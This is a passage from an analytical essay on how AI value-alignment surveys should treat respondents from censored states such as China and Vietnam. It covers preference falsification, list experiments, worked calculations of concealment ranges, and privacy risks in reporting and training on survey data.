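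The principle applies however people came by their opinions, so it is useful against the contamination argument. For the same reason, it gives the neighbour in Hanoi as much say as the woman, and supporters of the Chinese government as much say as its critics. Anyone who uses it to argue for including dissenters also has to accept including their opponents.

The principle also covers only people whom the decision affects. Residents of a country where a developer doesn't offer its chatbot have a weaker claim, though the system may still affect them indirectly, for example if foreigners use it to write about their country. Taken literally, the principle covers almost everybody, because a widely used system affects nearly everyone a little, and it doesn't settle how much say people should have when the effect on them is slight. It is more useful for deciding who must justify themselves. If a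 system affects people in a closed society, whoever leaves them out of the project owes them a reason.

### What goes missing with the "don't knows"

Excluding people can also make the result wrong. Analysts of American polls often set aside "don't know" answers and calculate percentages from the rest. Berinsky (1999), in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, examined 1992 survey data on whether the government should work to integrate schools. His models covered both who gave an opinion and which opinion they gave. He concluded that some people who said "don't know" opposed integration but hid it because that view was socially unacceptable, so the polls overstated support for integration.

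Berinsky, in *Silent Voices*, extends the analysis to welfare and war, and concludes that "don't know" answers often leave particular interests out of measured opinion. On welfare, the people left out are disproportionately poor or in favour of equality, so polls overstate opposition to a larger role for government. He calls this problem "exclusion bias", according to a 2005 review of the book, also titled *Silent Voices*. *Income Inequality and Opinion Expression Gap in the American Public* (2022), which uses 596 surveys of nearly 700,000 people, reports that poorer Americans more often say "don't know" when asked for the country's most important problem. Confidence may be part of the reason, as *The willingness to state an opinion* argues that people with lower incomes are less likely to feel that their political opinions are legitimate.

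None of this research is about censorship, but the same thing could easily happen under it. In a closed society, dissenting opinions are among the hardest to voice. Suppose that 640 of 1,000 respondents give the official answer, 160 give another and 200 say "don't know". If the analyst sets aside the "don't knows", measured support for the government is 80%. If 150 of the 200 are really dissenters and the other 50 agree with the government, true support is 69%. A project can therefore include a closed society and still lose many of its dissenters through a routine step in the analysis.

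Dropping a whole country is different. Berinsky's findings don't establish that including closed societies would make the aggregate more accurate, because that depends on how many of their residents answer sincerely. But the findings give a reason to expect that the people analysts leave out differ from those who remain, so a project can't assume that leaving them out is neutral.

### Does anyone have a right to be surveyed?

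A defender of exclusion can answer that a survey isn't an election. Most people will never be polled about AI, and nobody has wronged them. China has 1.4 billion people, so any one resident's chance of taking part is close to zero whatever the project decides.

That is right about individual places in the sample, but a project that rules out a country takes away the chance of being selected from everyone who lives there. Nobody has a right to sit on a particular jury, yet a court that struck every black citizen from the jury rolls would wrong all of those citizens, including the great majority who would never have served. A random survey offers everyone an equal chance, which is the feature Verba values. Krell, in *Silent Identities*, quotes a similar aim from Pew Research Center, that a good poll should give everyone "an equal voice about the issues of the day".

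The jury comparison is limited because courts are public institutions that citizens have to obey, while a survey company can usually question whomever it likes. A toothpaste maker that leaves Vietnam out of its market research wrongs nobody. But an AI project has a duty to people in Vietnam if it presents its aggregate as what humanity values and developers use the result to steer a system that affects their lives. If it claims only to report the views of people in 30 countries with a free press, it has promised much less. The objection to exclusion is slightly weaker still for online panels, which rely on volunteers and never gave everyone an equal chance to take part.

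### Is it prejudice to allow for fear?

Fricker's own account makes the charge harder to sustain. She thinks listeners should give a speaker as much credibility as the evidence of their truthfulness supports. She accepts that people have to use stereotypes when they judge strangers, and that this can be entirely proper. In her definition, which Luzzi quotes, a prejudicial stereotype resists counter-evidence because of some ethically bad feeling about the group. The belief that people in police states often hide their political opinions needn't be prejudicial in this way. It is sensible, and many of those people would agree with it in private.

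So a discount isn't unjust in Fricker's sense merely because it applies to a whole country. But it has to follow the evidence, and a uniform national discount doesn't. One possible explanation of Gallup's 93% is that 65% of Chinese respondents were sincerely optimistic and four in five of the others pretended to be. Out of 1,000 people, 650 would give the optimistic answer sincerely, 280 would give it falsely, and 70 would openly decline to give it. About 70% of the optimistic answers would be sincere (650 out of 930), while all of the dissenting answers would be, if nobody has a reason to fake dissent. The pressure that casts doubt on the official answer makes a dissenting answer more believable. A project that halves the weight of every Chinese response also halves the weight of those 70 dissenting answers, although it has no evidence against them.

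Discounting only the official answers would spare the dissenters, but it would make a respondent's weight depend on whether she agreed with her government. Loyal citizens who meant what they said could fairly complain. The method would also produce the wrong figure. If each optimistic answer counts for 70%, optimism comes out at about 90% (650 out of 720), far above the true 65%. This happens because the 280 people who pretended are dropped from the calculation instead of being counted as not optimistic.

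Critics of exclusion can also draw on Luzzi, who imagines a society where the majority accepts whatever members of a minority say as true, but insists that they never really know it. Nobody gives the minority too little credibility, yet the majority still wrongs them as knowers. In the same way, a project's researchers might believe that the neighbour in Hanoi sincerely wants chatbots to defer to officials, but deny that he has any good reason. The parallel is imperfect, because the majority's belief in Luzzi's cases is false and dogmatic, whereas it may well be true that the neighbour has heard only one side.

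An institution can also treat people unfairly when nobody in it is prejudiced. *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* mentions a height requirement for a profession, which disadvantages ethnic groups whose average height is lower. A list of excluded countries could be unfair in a similar way. A project would struggle to claim that it is only following the evidence if it would keep discounting a country's answers despite good evidence that people there were answering candidly, or if it exempted censored states that are allies of its own government.

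### What a frightened respondent loses

According to the forced-confession argument, the woman in Hanoi loses nothing when a project drops an answer that was never hers. That is true of that one answer, but a project that drops her as a respondent also discards the rest of her questionnaire, where she may have been frank about, for example, how a chatbot should talk to a grieving child. Leaving out only her answers to dangerous questions would also avoid misrepresenting her, and it would discard much less of what she really thinks.

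Exclusion takes more from her neighbour, because he meant what he said, and a sincere view deserves to be counted even when most people share it. In the example above, the 650 sincere optimists outnumber the 280 people who pretended by more than two to one. Deleting all 1,000 respondents to avoid misreporting those 280 looks like a poor trade.

Many governments refuse to treat a 99% vote for a dictator as the will of the people, partly because the voters heard only one side, and they don't think this insults the voters. Someone might cite this to defend exclusion. The comparison is good, but it supports something narrower. Those governments deny that the vote gives the dictator authority, but they can still accept that the voters have real opinions and that those opinions matter. A developer can likewise refuse to treat 93% as a mandate and still owe the respondents a hearing.

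### Is "disenfranchisement" the right word?

Disenfranchisement normally means taking away a vote, and survey respondents never had one. Even the Collective Intelligence Project's committed audiences promised only to consider the results. Fricker uses the word more loosely, calling a group informally disenfranchised when its members tend not to vote for complex social reasons, although nobody in particular is excluding them. That reasonably fits people whom no survey panel reaches, but not people who are deliberately excluded, since somebody is plainly responsible for that. The ordinary sense would fit if a company bound itself to follow a worldwide survey and then barred some of the people affected from taking part. Otherwise, "unequal hearing" is more accurate.

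The charge still holds as a complaint about the result and as a complaint on behalf of individuals, though one can apply without the other. An aggregate presented as representing the world misleads if it leaves part of the world out, whatever the motive. Excluding China could distort the result a lot, but Vietnam has too few respondents to change an average much. The complaint on behalf of individuals doesn't depend on numbers. A dissenter in Vietnam who answered candidly has as strong a claim to be heard as one in China, and people who sincerely hold the official view have a claim too. This complaint doesn't cover answers that people gave out of fear, or people whom a project failed to reach for ordinary practical reasons. A project can meet much of the complaint about the result by stating honestly whom its aggregate covers, but that doesn't help a dissenter who took a risk to answer, because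 her answer is still left out.

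## Reporting closed societies separately, with a worked example

A project that doubts some of its answers but can't justify discarding them can report them separately. This takes four steps:

1. Publish each country's distribution of answers, meaning how many people agreed, disagreed, said "don't know" or refused to answer.
2. Publish the aggregate twice, with closed societies and without them. The project should choose its list of closed societies before it sees the answers, so that nobody can suspect it of picking the countries whose opinions it disliked.
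3. State a range for concealment. This is the lowest and highest share of a group who could really hold a risky view, allowing for people who may be hiding it.
4. Say which figure will guide the AI system, again before seeing the answers.

Without the fourth step, the other three may change nothing. A project could publish every table and still train its system on the aggregate that leaves out closed societies. It would then be quarantining those societies' answers, even though anyone could look them up.

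### A precedent from fisheries

*The State of World Fisheries and Aquaculture* (2004), a report by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, opens with two tables, one for the world and one for the world excluding China. China reported a third of the world's fish production in 2002, and the agency believed that China's figures might have been too high since the early 1990s.

Outside researchers Reg Watson and Daniel Pauly had tried to measure the error by modelling the catch in 176,000 patches of ocean, according to Science News' *Fishy data hid decline in global catch*. They estimated that China's 1999 catch in its own waters was barely half the reported amount. If they were right, the world's marine catch had probably been falling since 1988, while official totals showed it roughly level. UN Atlas of the Oceans' *Reliability of FAO's fishery statistics* mentions "strong denial and political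 opposition" from China's agriculture ministry, which made no corrections.

The agency's table for the whole world shows the fish supply per person rising from 15.8 kg in 1998 to 16.2 kg in 2002. Its table without China shows the supply staying at about 13.2 kg.

The table without China isn't a corrected world total, because it leaves out the fish that Chinese boats catch. The true total presumably lies between the totals with and without China. But in an opinion survey, the true share can fall outside both aggregates, so a project also needs the range for concealment.

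### The example

Suppose researchers ask 10,000 people whether a chatbot should answer questions about wrongdoing by the user's own government. Saying yes is risky in closed societies.

Of the respondents, 6,000 live in open societies, and 70% of them, or 4,200 people, agree. The other 4,000 live in closed societies. Half of them, or 2,000, really agree, but 800 of those 2,000 (40%) hide it and say they disagree. Only the remaining 1,200 say they agree, so the project measures 30% agreement in the closed group, although the true figure is 50%.

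| Treatment of the closed group | Calculation | Share who agree |
|---|---|---|
| True opinions, if anyone knew them | (4,200 + 2,000) ÷ 10,000 | 62% |
| Count answers as reported | (4,200 + 1,200) ÷ 10,000 | 54% |
| Drop them | 4,200 ÷ 6,000 | 70% |
| Give them half weight | (4,200 + 600) ÷ (6,000 + 2,000) | 60% |

Counting the answers as reported and dropping them are both wrong by eight points, in opposite directions. Half weight comes within two points of the truth, which makes discounting look like a sensible compromise, but this is luck. If each closed-society answer has weight w, the result is

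(4,200 + 1,200w) ÷ (6,000 + 4,000w)

and it equals 62% when w is 0.375. Nobody could choose that weight without already knowing that 40% of the people who agree were hiding it. If nobody were hiding anything, the right weight would be 1. If half of those who agree were hiding it, the right weight would be about 0.17. The project would see the same 70% and 30% in every case.

Researchers who knew the concealment rate could correct the figure instead, as an economist would with GDP growth. If 60% of those who agree say so, dividing the reported 30% by 0.6 gives the true 50%.

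### Stating a range

A project that doesn't know the rate can still say what would follow from different rates. If t is the true share who agree and c is the fraction of them who hide it, the reported share r is

r = t(1 − c), so t = r ÷ (1 − c)

This is the relation behind the Gallup figures for China, rewritten in terms of dissenters. Suppose the project team thinks c is between zero and a half. With r at 30%, the true share lies between 30% and 60%. Adding the 4,200 who agree in open societies gives a pooled share between 54% and 66%, which includes the true 62%.

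For a result of 30% among 4,000 randomly chosen people, the usual margin of error is about 1.4 points either way, while the range for concealment in the closed group is 30 points wide. A report that gives only the margin of error therefore makes the closed-society figure look far more certain than it is.

This affects the aggregate more when the closed group is a larger share of the sample. Here the group makes up 40% of the sample, so a 30-point range in the group becomes a 12-point range in the aggregate. If it made up 1%, about Vietnam's share of the world's population, the aggregate range would be only 0.3 points. The views of people in small countries will therefore be visible only if the project publishes separate figures for those countries.

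The range also depends heavily on the upper limit for c. In Gallup's survey, 7% of Chinese respondents didn't give the optimistic answer. With a limit of one half, the true share without an optimistic view is at most 14%, but with a limit of nine in ten it could be as high as 70%. A project has to defend its limit with evidence about how often people conceal their views, preferably from the same country and on a similar question. If it has none, it should publish the range for several limits instead of choosing one because it gives a narrow range.

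### What dropping does to the people who spoke up

The 1,200 people in the closed group who openly agreed took a risk, and dropping the group deletes their answers. As with the Gallup figures, the dissenting answers are also the most credible in the group, because everyone who said "agree" meant it, while 800 of the 2,800 "disagree" answers (29%) are false.

In return, dropping the group moves the result from 54% to 70%, closer to what these people want. Someone who cared only about the outcome might accept that trade on their behalf.

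Dropping the closed group is a bad choice whenever its dissenters disagree with the majority in open societies, which they may. Suppose the question is whether a chatbot should put religious teaching above state law when the two conflict. In open societies, 20% agree. In closed societies, where believers may face punishment, 50% agree but again only 30% say so. The true pooled share is 32%. Counting answers as reported gives 24%, and dropping the closed group gives 20%, which is even further from the true share.

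No discount helps in this case, because a weighted average of 20% and 30% can't reach the true figure of 32%. The true figure also lies above both published aggregates, 24% and 20%. The range for concealment does include it. If up to half of those who agree may be hiding dissent, the pooled share lies between 24% and 36%.

### If concealment runs both ways

All these calculations assume that people who agree may pretend to disagree, but that nobody who disagrees pretends to agree. That is reasonable when only agreeing is dangerous, but it won't always hold. Some respondents may tell a foreign survey company what they think foreigners want to hear. Others click without reading, which misclassifies people in both directions.

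Let d be the share of people who really disagree but say "agree". The reported share becomes

r = t(1 − c) + d(1 − t)

If c can be as high as a half and d as high as 10%, the true share behind a reported 30% could be anywhere from 22% to 60%, and the pooled range widens to 51–66%. The true share could then be lower than the reported one.

Dissenting answers also become a little less credible. If 10% of the 2,000 people who really disagree said "agree", 200 of the 1,400 "agree" answers would be false, or 14%. Among the "disagree" answers, 800 of 2,600 would be false, or 31%. The dissenting "agree" answers would still be more credible than the "disagree" answers, but researchers could no longer assume that every one was sincere.

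### A real survey that reports China both ways

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) come close to this procedure in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which reports an experiment on how people want governments and companies to regulate AI. The survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 people for the experiment in December 2025, from Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg class China, which had 2,036 respondents, as a closed autocracy. Their categories come from V-Dem, a project that rates political regimes.

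Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, had either governments or technology firms write the rules, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features were assigned at random, so the difference in how often people chose proposals with and without a feature shows how much that feature mattered to them.

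Lundgren and Tallberg publish results for all seven countries pooled and for each country separately. They don't publish a pooled result without China, but a reader can estimate one by averaging the other six countries' results, since the samples are almost the same size. The figures below show how many percentage points more often people chose a proposal with the first feature than one with the second.

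| Feature | All seven | China | Other six (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rather than innovation | 12.5 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Government rather than firms | 2.9 | 10.5 | 1.6 |
| International rather than national | 2.9 | −4.0 | 4.2 |

Including China changes the size of every pooled preference but not its direction. The pooled preference for government authority is nearly twice as strong with China as without it, while the preferences for safety and for international rules are weaker. Among Chinese respondents, the preference for safety is too small to be statistically distinguishable from zero.

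A developer who read only the pooled result would learn that people prefer international regulation but miss that Chinese respondents prefer national regulation. A developer who saw only the six-country figure would also miss this. The country results also help readers who would exclude a different set of countries. V-Dem classifies India as an electoral autocracy, and readers who want to exclude both India and China can average the remaining five countries. The preference for safety then rises to about 16.7 points, while the other two preferences barely change.

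These pooled figures give each country about one-seventh of the weight. If countries were weighted by population, China and India would dominate, and the preference for international rules would shrink to a little over one point. A project that publishes an aggregate with and without closed societies should therefore also state how it weights countries.

The study doesn't give a range for concealment. Its supplement contains checks on weighting, inattentive respondents, the order of questions and proposals, and interactions between features, but no test for self-censorship or discussion of it. The consent form includes a promise that answers will be "strictly confidential", which can prevent self-censorship only if respondents believe it.

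The design itself may offer some protection, because someone who picks a proposal with three features doesn't reveal which one she liked. But some pairs of proposals differ in only one feature, so choosing between them reveals her preference. Lundgren and Tallberg don't present the design as a safeguard.

The two proposals in a pair had the same level, national or international, about 43% of the time, so those pairs can't be used to measure which level people prefer. In the remaining pairs, Chinese respondents must have chosen the national proposal roughly 53.5% of the time to produce the published gap of four points. Concealment could produce the same figure if opinion were evenly split and caution led respondents to switch 7% of their choices for international rules to national ones. The preference for government authority would take more concealment to produce from an even split, in about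 18% of the choices for technology firms.

None of this shows that Chinese respondents were hiding anything. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are reluctant to give up control, and American respondents showed no clear preference for international rules either. But 7% is a low enough threshold that the Chinese preference for national rules needs a warning about concealment, which the paper could have given in one sentence.

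Publishing the spread of answers as well as the averages would help, because an average doesn't show how uniform the answers are. When asked whether AI needs regulation, Chinese respondents gave the highest average, 5.59 on a seven-point scale, and by far the most uniform answers. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.00, compared with 1.44 to 1.97 in the other countries. Such uniformity could come from real agreement, caution or habits in using rating scales. Lundgren and Tallberg favour the last explanation for a related pattern, in which Chinese respondents rated all the proposals more highly.

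### Does the label work as a discount?

Critics of exclusion could fairly suspect that separate reporting has much the same effect. If a project publishes the answers from closed societies in a separate row with a warning, readers may ignore the row and leave those answers unused.

How readers respond to warnings is an empirical question, but a warning can at least be worded so that it doesn't invite them to disregard respondents from closed societies. In the example about government wrongdoing, readers of a note like "these answers may be unreliable" can't tell whether the reported figure is too high or too low, and they may well rely on the 70% from open societies instead. A better note would say that 30% agreed, that the true share is probably higher because agreeing is risky, and that it could be as high as 60%. Readers would then have reason to suspect more dissent than the figure shows,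 rather than to disregard the group.

The project should also apply the same rule to open societies, because people conceal their views there too. In the survey data that Berinsky studied, Americans hid their opposition to school integration. Reporting a range for every sensitive question in every country would tie the note to the question instead of stigmatizing a nationality. The ranges would usually be much narrower where people risk only embarrassment.

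Even with these measures, a developer could privately ignore the closed group. Stating in advance which figure will guide the system does more to prevent this, because outsiders can then compare the system's behaviour with what the project promised.

### Can a small row expose the people in it?

Separate reporting can also reveal what individual respondents said, a risk that dropping them avoids. A proportional sample of 1,000 people would include about a dozen from Vietnam. If all 12 gave the same answer, anyone who knew that a neighbour had taken part would know what she said. If the project also broke the results down by age and region, one woman over 60 from a rural province might be the only respondent in her row.

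Leaving out the small row doesn't solve the problem if the project publishes exact counts for both aggregates. Suppose 620 of all 1,000 respondents agree, including 617 of the 988 outside Vietnam. Readers can subtract to find that 3 of the 12 Vietnamese respondents agree. Rounding to whole percentages would hide this, since both shares come to 62%.

Training AI systems on the data creates a related risk. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, fine-tuned a language model on average answers from different regions in the World Values Survey. An attacker with access to the model's internal parameters could often tell which region a record came from. This exposes a group's views rather than a named person's, so it is weaker evidence of danger to individual respondents than the subtraction example. But it shows that averaging answers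 before training may not hide where they came from.

Qi and colleagues tested ways to protect the data, and the best was usually the simplest. Randomised response replaces some of the answers used for training with others chosen at random, so an attacker can't be sure that any of them is real. A number called ε sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values protecting more. If a question has K possible answers, the method keeps the real one with probability

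e^ε ÷ (e^ε + K − 1)

With four possible answers to a question, an ε of 1 changes about half of the recorded answers. An ε of 9 changes fewer than one in 2,000, so it probably changes none in a training set of 1,500. The accuracy of the protected model approached that of the unprotected one as ε rose towards 10, but by then very little protection was left. A project that adds noise to protect its respondents should publish its ε, because "differentially private" can describe a setting that changes half of the answers or one that changes almost none.

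For published tables, ordinary precautions should deal with most of the danger. The project can set a minimum number of respondents for each row, round its percentages, and leave out breakdowns by age or region in small samples. It can also combine several rounds until a country has enough respondents, or merge several closed societies into one row. But Vietnamese and Iranian dissenters may have little in common, and a merged row hides them both. China can have its own row, since its share of even a small proportional sample is large enough.

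If a country has so few respondents that publishing any row of their answers would be unsafe, the project can include those answers in the aggregate and publish only the number of respondents from that country. Their answers then have some influence on the overall results, but nobody can read them from a table.

### One system, many rows

The most serious objection for developers is that an AI system may need a single default. A chatbot either answers a question about government wrongdoing or declines to, so a developer with separate results for ten countries still has to choose one default, and she may use whichever aggregate is most convenient.

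*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compares language models' answers to 144 World Values Survey questions with the answers of people in 66 countries. It concludes that one model can't match every country at once and proposes the average human distribution as the ideal target. A developer who accepts that target still has to decide how to compute the average, including the disputed question of how to treat responses from closed societies.

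Separate reporting can't remove the choice, but it can show when the choice doesn't affect the decision. Suppose the developer decides beforehand that the chatbot will answer questions about government wrongdoing if more than half of people want it to. The pooled range is 54% to 66%, and the figure without closed societies is 70%, all above the threshold. She can therefore go ahead without determining how many people were hiding their views.

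If her threshold were 60%, the result would clear it with the closed group dropped, but not with that group's answers counted as reported. She would then have to say that the survey doesn't decide the matter. She could look for better evidence about concealment, or ask which mistake would do more harm. There is a good case for answering questions about government wrongdoing, because a user who doesn't want to discuss it can avoid the subject, but one who does can't get an answer from a chatbot that refuses.

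Letting a single row determine the outcome is riskier. To protect minorities, a developer might block any default that two-thirds of people in any one country oppose. In the example, 70% of the closed group say they disagree, but only 50% really do. The rule would therefore block a default that half the people there want, because some of them fear the government too much to say so.

### Different behaviour in different regions

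A developer can avoid a single default by making the system behave differently in different places. People in open and closed societies would each get what they asked for, and neither group would outvote the other. This is a good solution for many questions. If Vietnamese and Canadian users want a chatbot to talk about grief in different ways, and nobody runs a risk by saying so, there is little reason to average their wishes.

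On politically dangerous questions, a regional version would reproduce respondents' concealment of their views. In the example, only 30% said they wanted the system to discuss government wrongdoing, so a version built for closed societies would decline to. Half the sample would get what they want, but the other 2,000 people would not, including the 1,200 who took the risk of saying what they wanted. The government's preferred default would appear to have public support even though the population is evenly divided.

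Researchers can already bring models' answers closer to a country's survey results. Liu and colleagues scored how closely eight models matched the Chinese answers in the World Values Survey, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Asking the questions in Chinese instead of English raised the average score from 0.812 to 0.837. Also telling the models to answer as Chinese people and showing them sample answers from China raised it to 0.877. These scores measure agreement with what Chinese respondents told interviewers, so a model that reproduced every falsified answer would score higher than one that correctly guessed what respondents believed.

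Governments have noticed that regional versions of chatbots could serve their interests. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reports that OpenAI was discussing a special version of ChatGPT with G42, an Emirati company whose chairman is the president's brother and national security adviser. One person who worked on the project said that the United Arab Emirates hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI planned to keep the global version available there, with changes where Emirati law prohibits certain content.

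OpenAI has since published limits on such changes. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that local versions of ChatGPT may differ in language or tone but can't change "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires information to be removed, ChatGPT will tell the user what type is missing and why, so the user at least knows there is more to find out.

These rules do not fully prevent the problem in the example. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, lets localisation change only the lowest tier of rules, called guidelines, "except as it relates to legal compliance". In a closed society the government writes the laws, so the exception applies where users most need protection from that government. A survey about values also mostly concerns matters other than facts, such as how readily a chatbot should criticise officials.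 A developer could perhaps adjust a default of that kind to match local survey results without altering any fact.

A developer can reduce the danger by letting regional surveys set defaults only on questions where nobody has much reason to hide an opinion. For other questions, it can keep one global default and let individual users change it. Someone in Hanoi who prefers a more deferential chatbot could then choose one without changing the setting for her neighbours. This works only if the less deferential setting is legal where she lives and the authorities can't see which setting she picked.

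## Whether dissent shows up in survey answers from censored states

Excluding survey respondents from censored states silences dissenters only to the extent that they would have told interviewers what they think.

Kuran's account of preference falsification distinguishes a person's private preference, what she really wants, from her public preference, what she tells others she wants. She loses some self-respect by lying about her views, but she may lose her job or her freedom by telling the truth. She weighs these losses against each other, and the balance shifts when other people begin to speak. Kuran used this to explain why communist governments that seemed secure fell so quickly. Many people had hidden their opposition from one another, so each underestimated how widely others shared it.

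Respondents may well answer a survey as if they were speaking in public. Many people in authoritarian countries believe that the government commissioned the survey, whatever the interviewer tells them. A dissenter can then speak openly, say "don't know" or answer as a loyal citizen would.

### How a list experiment works

Suppose researchers running a list experiment split people at random into two groups. The first group reads three harmless statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan", and each person reports only how many they agree with. The average is 1.5. The second group reads the same three statements plus "I support the country's leader", and the average is 2.1. Because the groups were split at random, the difference of 0.6 gives an estimate that six in ten people support the leader. If nine in ten say so when asked directly, researchers usually interpret the gap of 30 percentage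 points as concealment.

Someone who answers "two" doesn't reveal whether she agrees with the sensitive statement. But if she agrees with all four statements or with none, her number reveals her opinion, so researchers try to choose harmless statements that few people would all accept or all reject. Another problem in face-to-face interviews is that some respondents count the items on their fingers.

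The price of this protection is precision. If n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups and s is the standard deviation of the numbers people report, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of one item, a list experiment has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. A direct question put to all 2,000 would have a margin of about two. A project like *Global Dialogues* can't just add a list experiment to its usual round, because even in a sample of 1,000 people drawn in proportion to countries' populations, the margin would be about 30 points for China and more than 100 for Vietnam.

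### China

Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, reports that every survey he has seen with direct questions finds high support for the government. He thinks those figures are inflated, since no leader has 95% approval, but it is unclear by how much.

The largest estimates come from Carter, Carter and Schick, who surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November, with quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province. Asked directly in June, 94% said they supported Xi Jinping, 91% said the government worked for the people and 86% said China's system of government was best. In the list experiments, the three figures were 65–70%, about 65% and just over 50%. When asked directly, about 5% of the sample said they would not join a protest because they feared repression (8% of the 64% who said they would not join one). The list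 estimate was nearly 40%.

Ethnic minorities seem to have concealed the most. When asked directly, they were more likely than Han Chinese, the majority group, to say they supported Xi, but in the list experiments they were about 20 points less likely to support him. That reversal is hard to explain unless fear affected their direct answers.

Other teams' estimates of the gap range from 4 to 28 points. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments online and found gaps of 16 to 22 points. According to Truex, the published version reports larger gaps, of 24.5 to 26.5 points. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 internet users in 2018 and found that 90.4% expressed trust in the central government when asked directly, compared with an estimated 76.7% in a list experiment. They also cite a gap of 28 points found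 by Li, Shi and Zhu, and one of 4 points found by Wenfang Tang in 2012–13.

Of these political trust experiments, only Tang's has a nationally representative sample, which is a good reason to take it seriously. But he used face-to-face interviews, where people could count on their fingers, and an outsider could have checked some of his harmless statements, such as whether someone goes to a sports match every week. Both would make a nervous respondent feel less protected. The experiments were also run in different years, and people may have become more cautious since 2013. The online samples give people more privacy from an interviewer, but they tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the country's population. Truex says that nobody has yet combined a good national sample with a valid method for sensitive questions, and that he has never seen a survey that represented Tibetans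 or Uyghurs adequately.

Comparing questions is more useful here than comparing teams, because Nicholson and Huang asked the same people about several subjects. Support was higher when people were asked directly than in the list estimates, by 5.3 points for trust in local government, 13.7 for the central government and 22.6 for the removal of the presidential term limit, which had happened weeks earlier. On the term limit, 59.6% of those who took a side approved when asked directly, compared with a list estimate of 37%. These figures are imprecise. The confidence interval for trust in local government, estimated at 67%, extends below 50%, so a five-point gap is small relative to the error. But the order of the gaps makes sense, since criticising a county office is safer than questioning how long the president may rule.

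Respondents also overstate their support for the government for reasons other than fear. Nicholson and Huang measured self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to make a good impression. People who scored high on it overstated their trust in the central government more than others did, but there was no such difference for local government. Truex mentions the possibility that respondents who learned official ideology at school treat a survey as an exam and try to give the standard answer.

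### Varied answers on policy

Respondents disagree much more openly when questions are about policy and don't mention leaders. *Public Opinion in China*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes surveys that Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu conducted in 2018 and 2019. Almost 60% of respondents thought people should be allowed to express views on government policy, whether positive or negative, and a large minority opposed limits on assembly and demonstrations. The respondents were urban internet users, who may be more liberal than other people in China, but they gave these answers when asked directly.

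Varied answers could still be careless. Pan and Xu (2025), in *Gauging preference stability under authoritarianism*, tested this by surveying the same people twice. They recontacted 55% of 891 urban adults after a month, and 80% of 992 Chinese students, some of them studying in the United States, after a year. The adults' two sets of answers on political liberalism, which covers matters such as elections and press freedom, had a correlation of about 0.75, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The students' correlation over a year was 0.59, based on fewer questions. Pan and Xu consider this level of stability comparable to that in democracies.

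Stable answers aren't necessarily sincere, because a frightened person can give the same false answer twice. But the answers vary more than they would if everyone were repeating the official line. Pan and Xu reduced the pressure on respondents by avoiding current events and the most sensitive subjects, while still asking about matters related to one-party rule. Their *Supplementary Materials for Gauging Preference Stability under Authoritarianism* list a survey item stating that Western multi-party systems don't suit China, which 6% to 9% of people left unanswered.

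Dissenters don't all want what an outsider might expect. Truex describes a survey by Jee and Zhang, which used a method for sensitive questions and found that about 42% of respondents opposed the existing authoritarian system. About half of those opponents also rejected multi-party democracy. Researchers who assume that hidden opinion in China favors Western liberalism would misread many of the people they hope to hear from.

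### Russia

Russians seem to conceal less. In early 2015, Timothy Frye and colleagues measured support for Vladimir Putin using both direct questions and list experiments. About 87% of respondents approved of him when asked directly, compared with an estimated 80% or so in the list experiments, so most of his popularity looked real.

In 2023, after further experiments, the same researchers published new list estimates, which were lower, but warned that lists can produce low figures for reasons unrelated to fear. They call this problem artificial deflation. If one in ten people overlooks a statement she agrees with because her list has four statements instead of three, the average for the longer list falls by 0.1, and approval appears to drop by ten points although nobody has hidden anything. True approval may therefore be close to the figure in ordinary polls.

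Carter, Carter and Schick call their list estimates for China an upper bound on support, because people worried about online surveillance may be guarded even when they report only a number. That is right if leftover fear is the only source of error. If deflation also lowers the estimates, true support could be higher, and the figure isn't a bound in either direction. Estimated support was lowest for the question that implicated Xi least, which Carter and colleagues read as a sign of leftover fear. It could also mean that some people like Xi better than they like the system.

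Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub ran an online list experiment on support for the war in Ukraine with 3,000 Russians in 2022. When asked directly, 71% said they supported the war, but the list estimate was 61%. Concealment was greatest among people who got their news mainly from state-controlled television, so a project can't assume that heavy exposure to state media makes people sincere supporters.

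### What share of dissenters speaks up?

Researchers usually report concealment as a gap in percentage points, but the dispute over exclusion turns on a different number, which is the share of dissenters who decline to give the approved answer when asked directly. If D is the percentage who approve when asked directly and L is the list estimate, that share is

(100 − D) ÷ (100 − L)

When asked directly, 6% of respondents did not express approval of Xi, while the list experiment implies that 30–35% don't support him. Between 17% and 20% of the non-supporters therefore revealed this in their direct answers.

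| Subject | Source | Direct | List | Non-supporters who showed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, 2020 | Carter, Carter and Schick | 94% | 65–70% | 17–20% |
| China's central government, 2018 | Nicholson and Huang | 90.4% | 76.7% | 41% |
| End of the term limit, 2018 | Nicholson and Huang | 59.6% | 37.0% | 64% |
| China's central government, 2012–13 | Tang | 92% | 88% | 67% |
| Chinese local government, 2018 | Nicholson and Huang | 72.3% | 67.0% | 84% |
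| Vladimir Putin, 2015 | Frye and colleagues | 87% | 80% | 65% |
| War in Ukraine, 2022 | Chapkovski and Schaub | 71% | 61% | 74% |

The figures in the last column are rough because they assume that nobody pretends to oppose the government, count undecided people as non-supporters, and include all the error in the list estimates. If true support for Xi were 79%, about nine points above the top of the range, 29% of non-supporters would have shown their lack of support in their answers.

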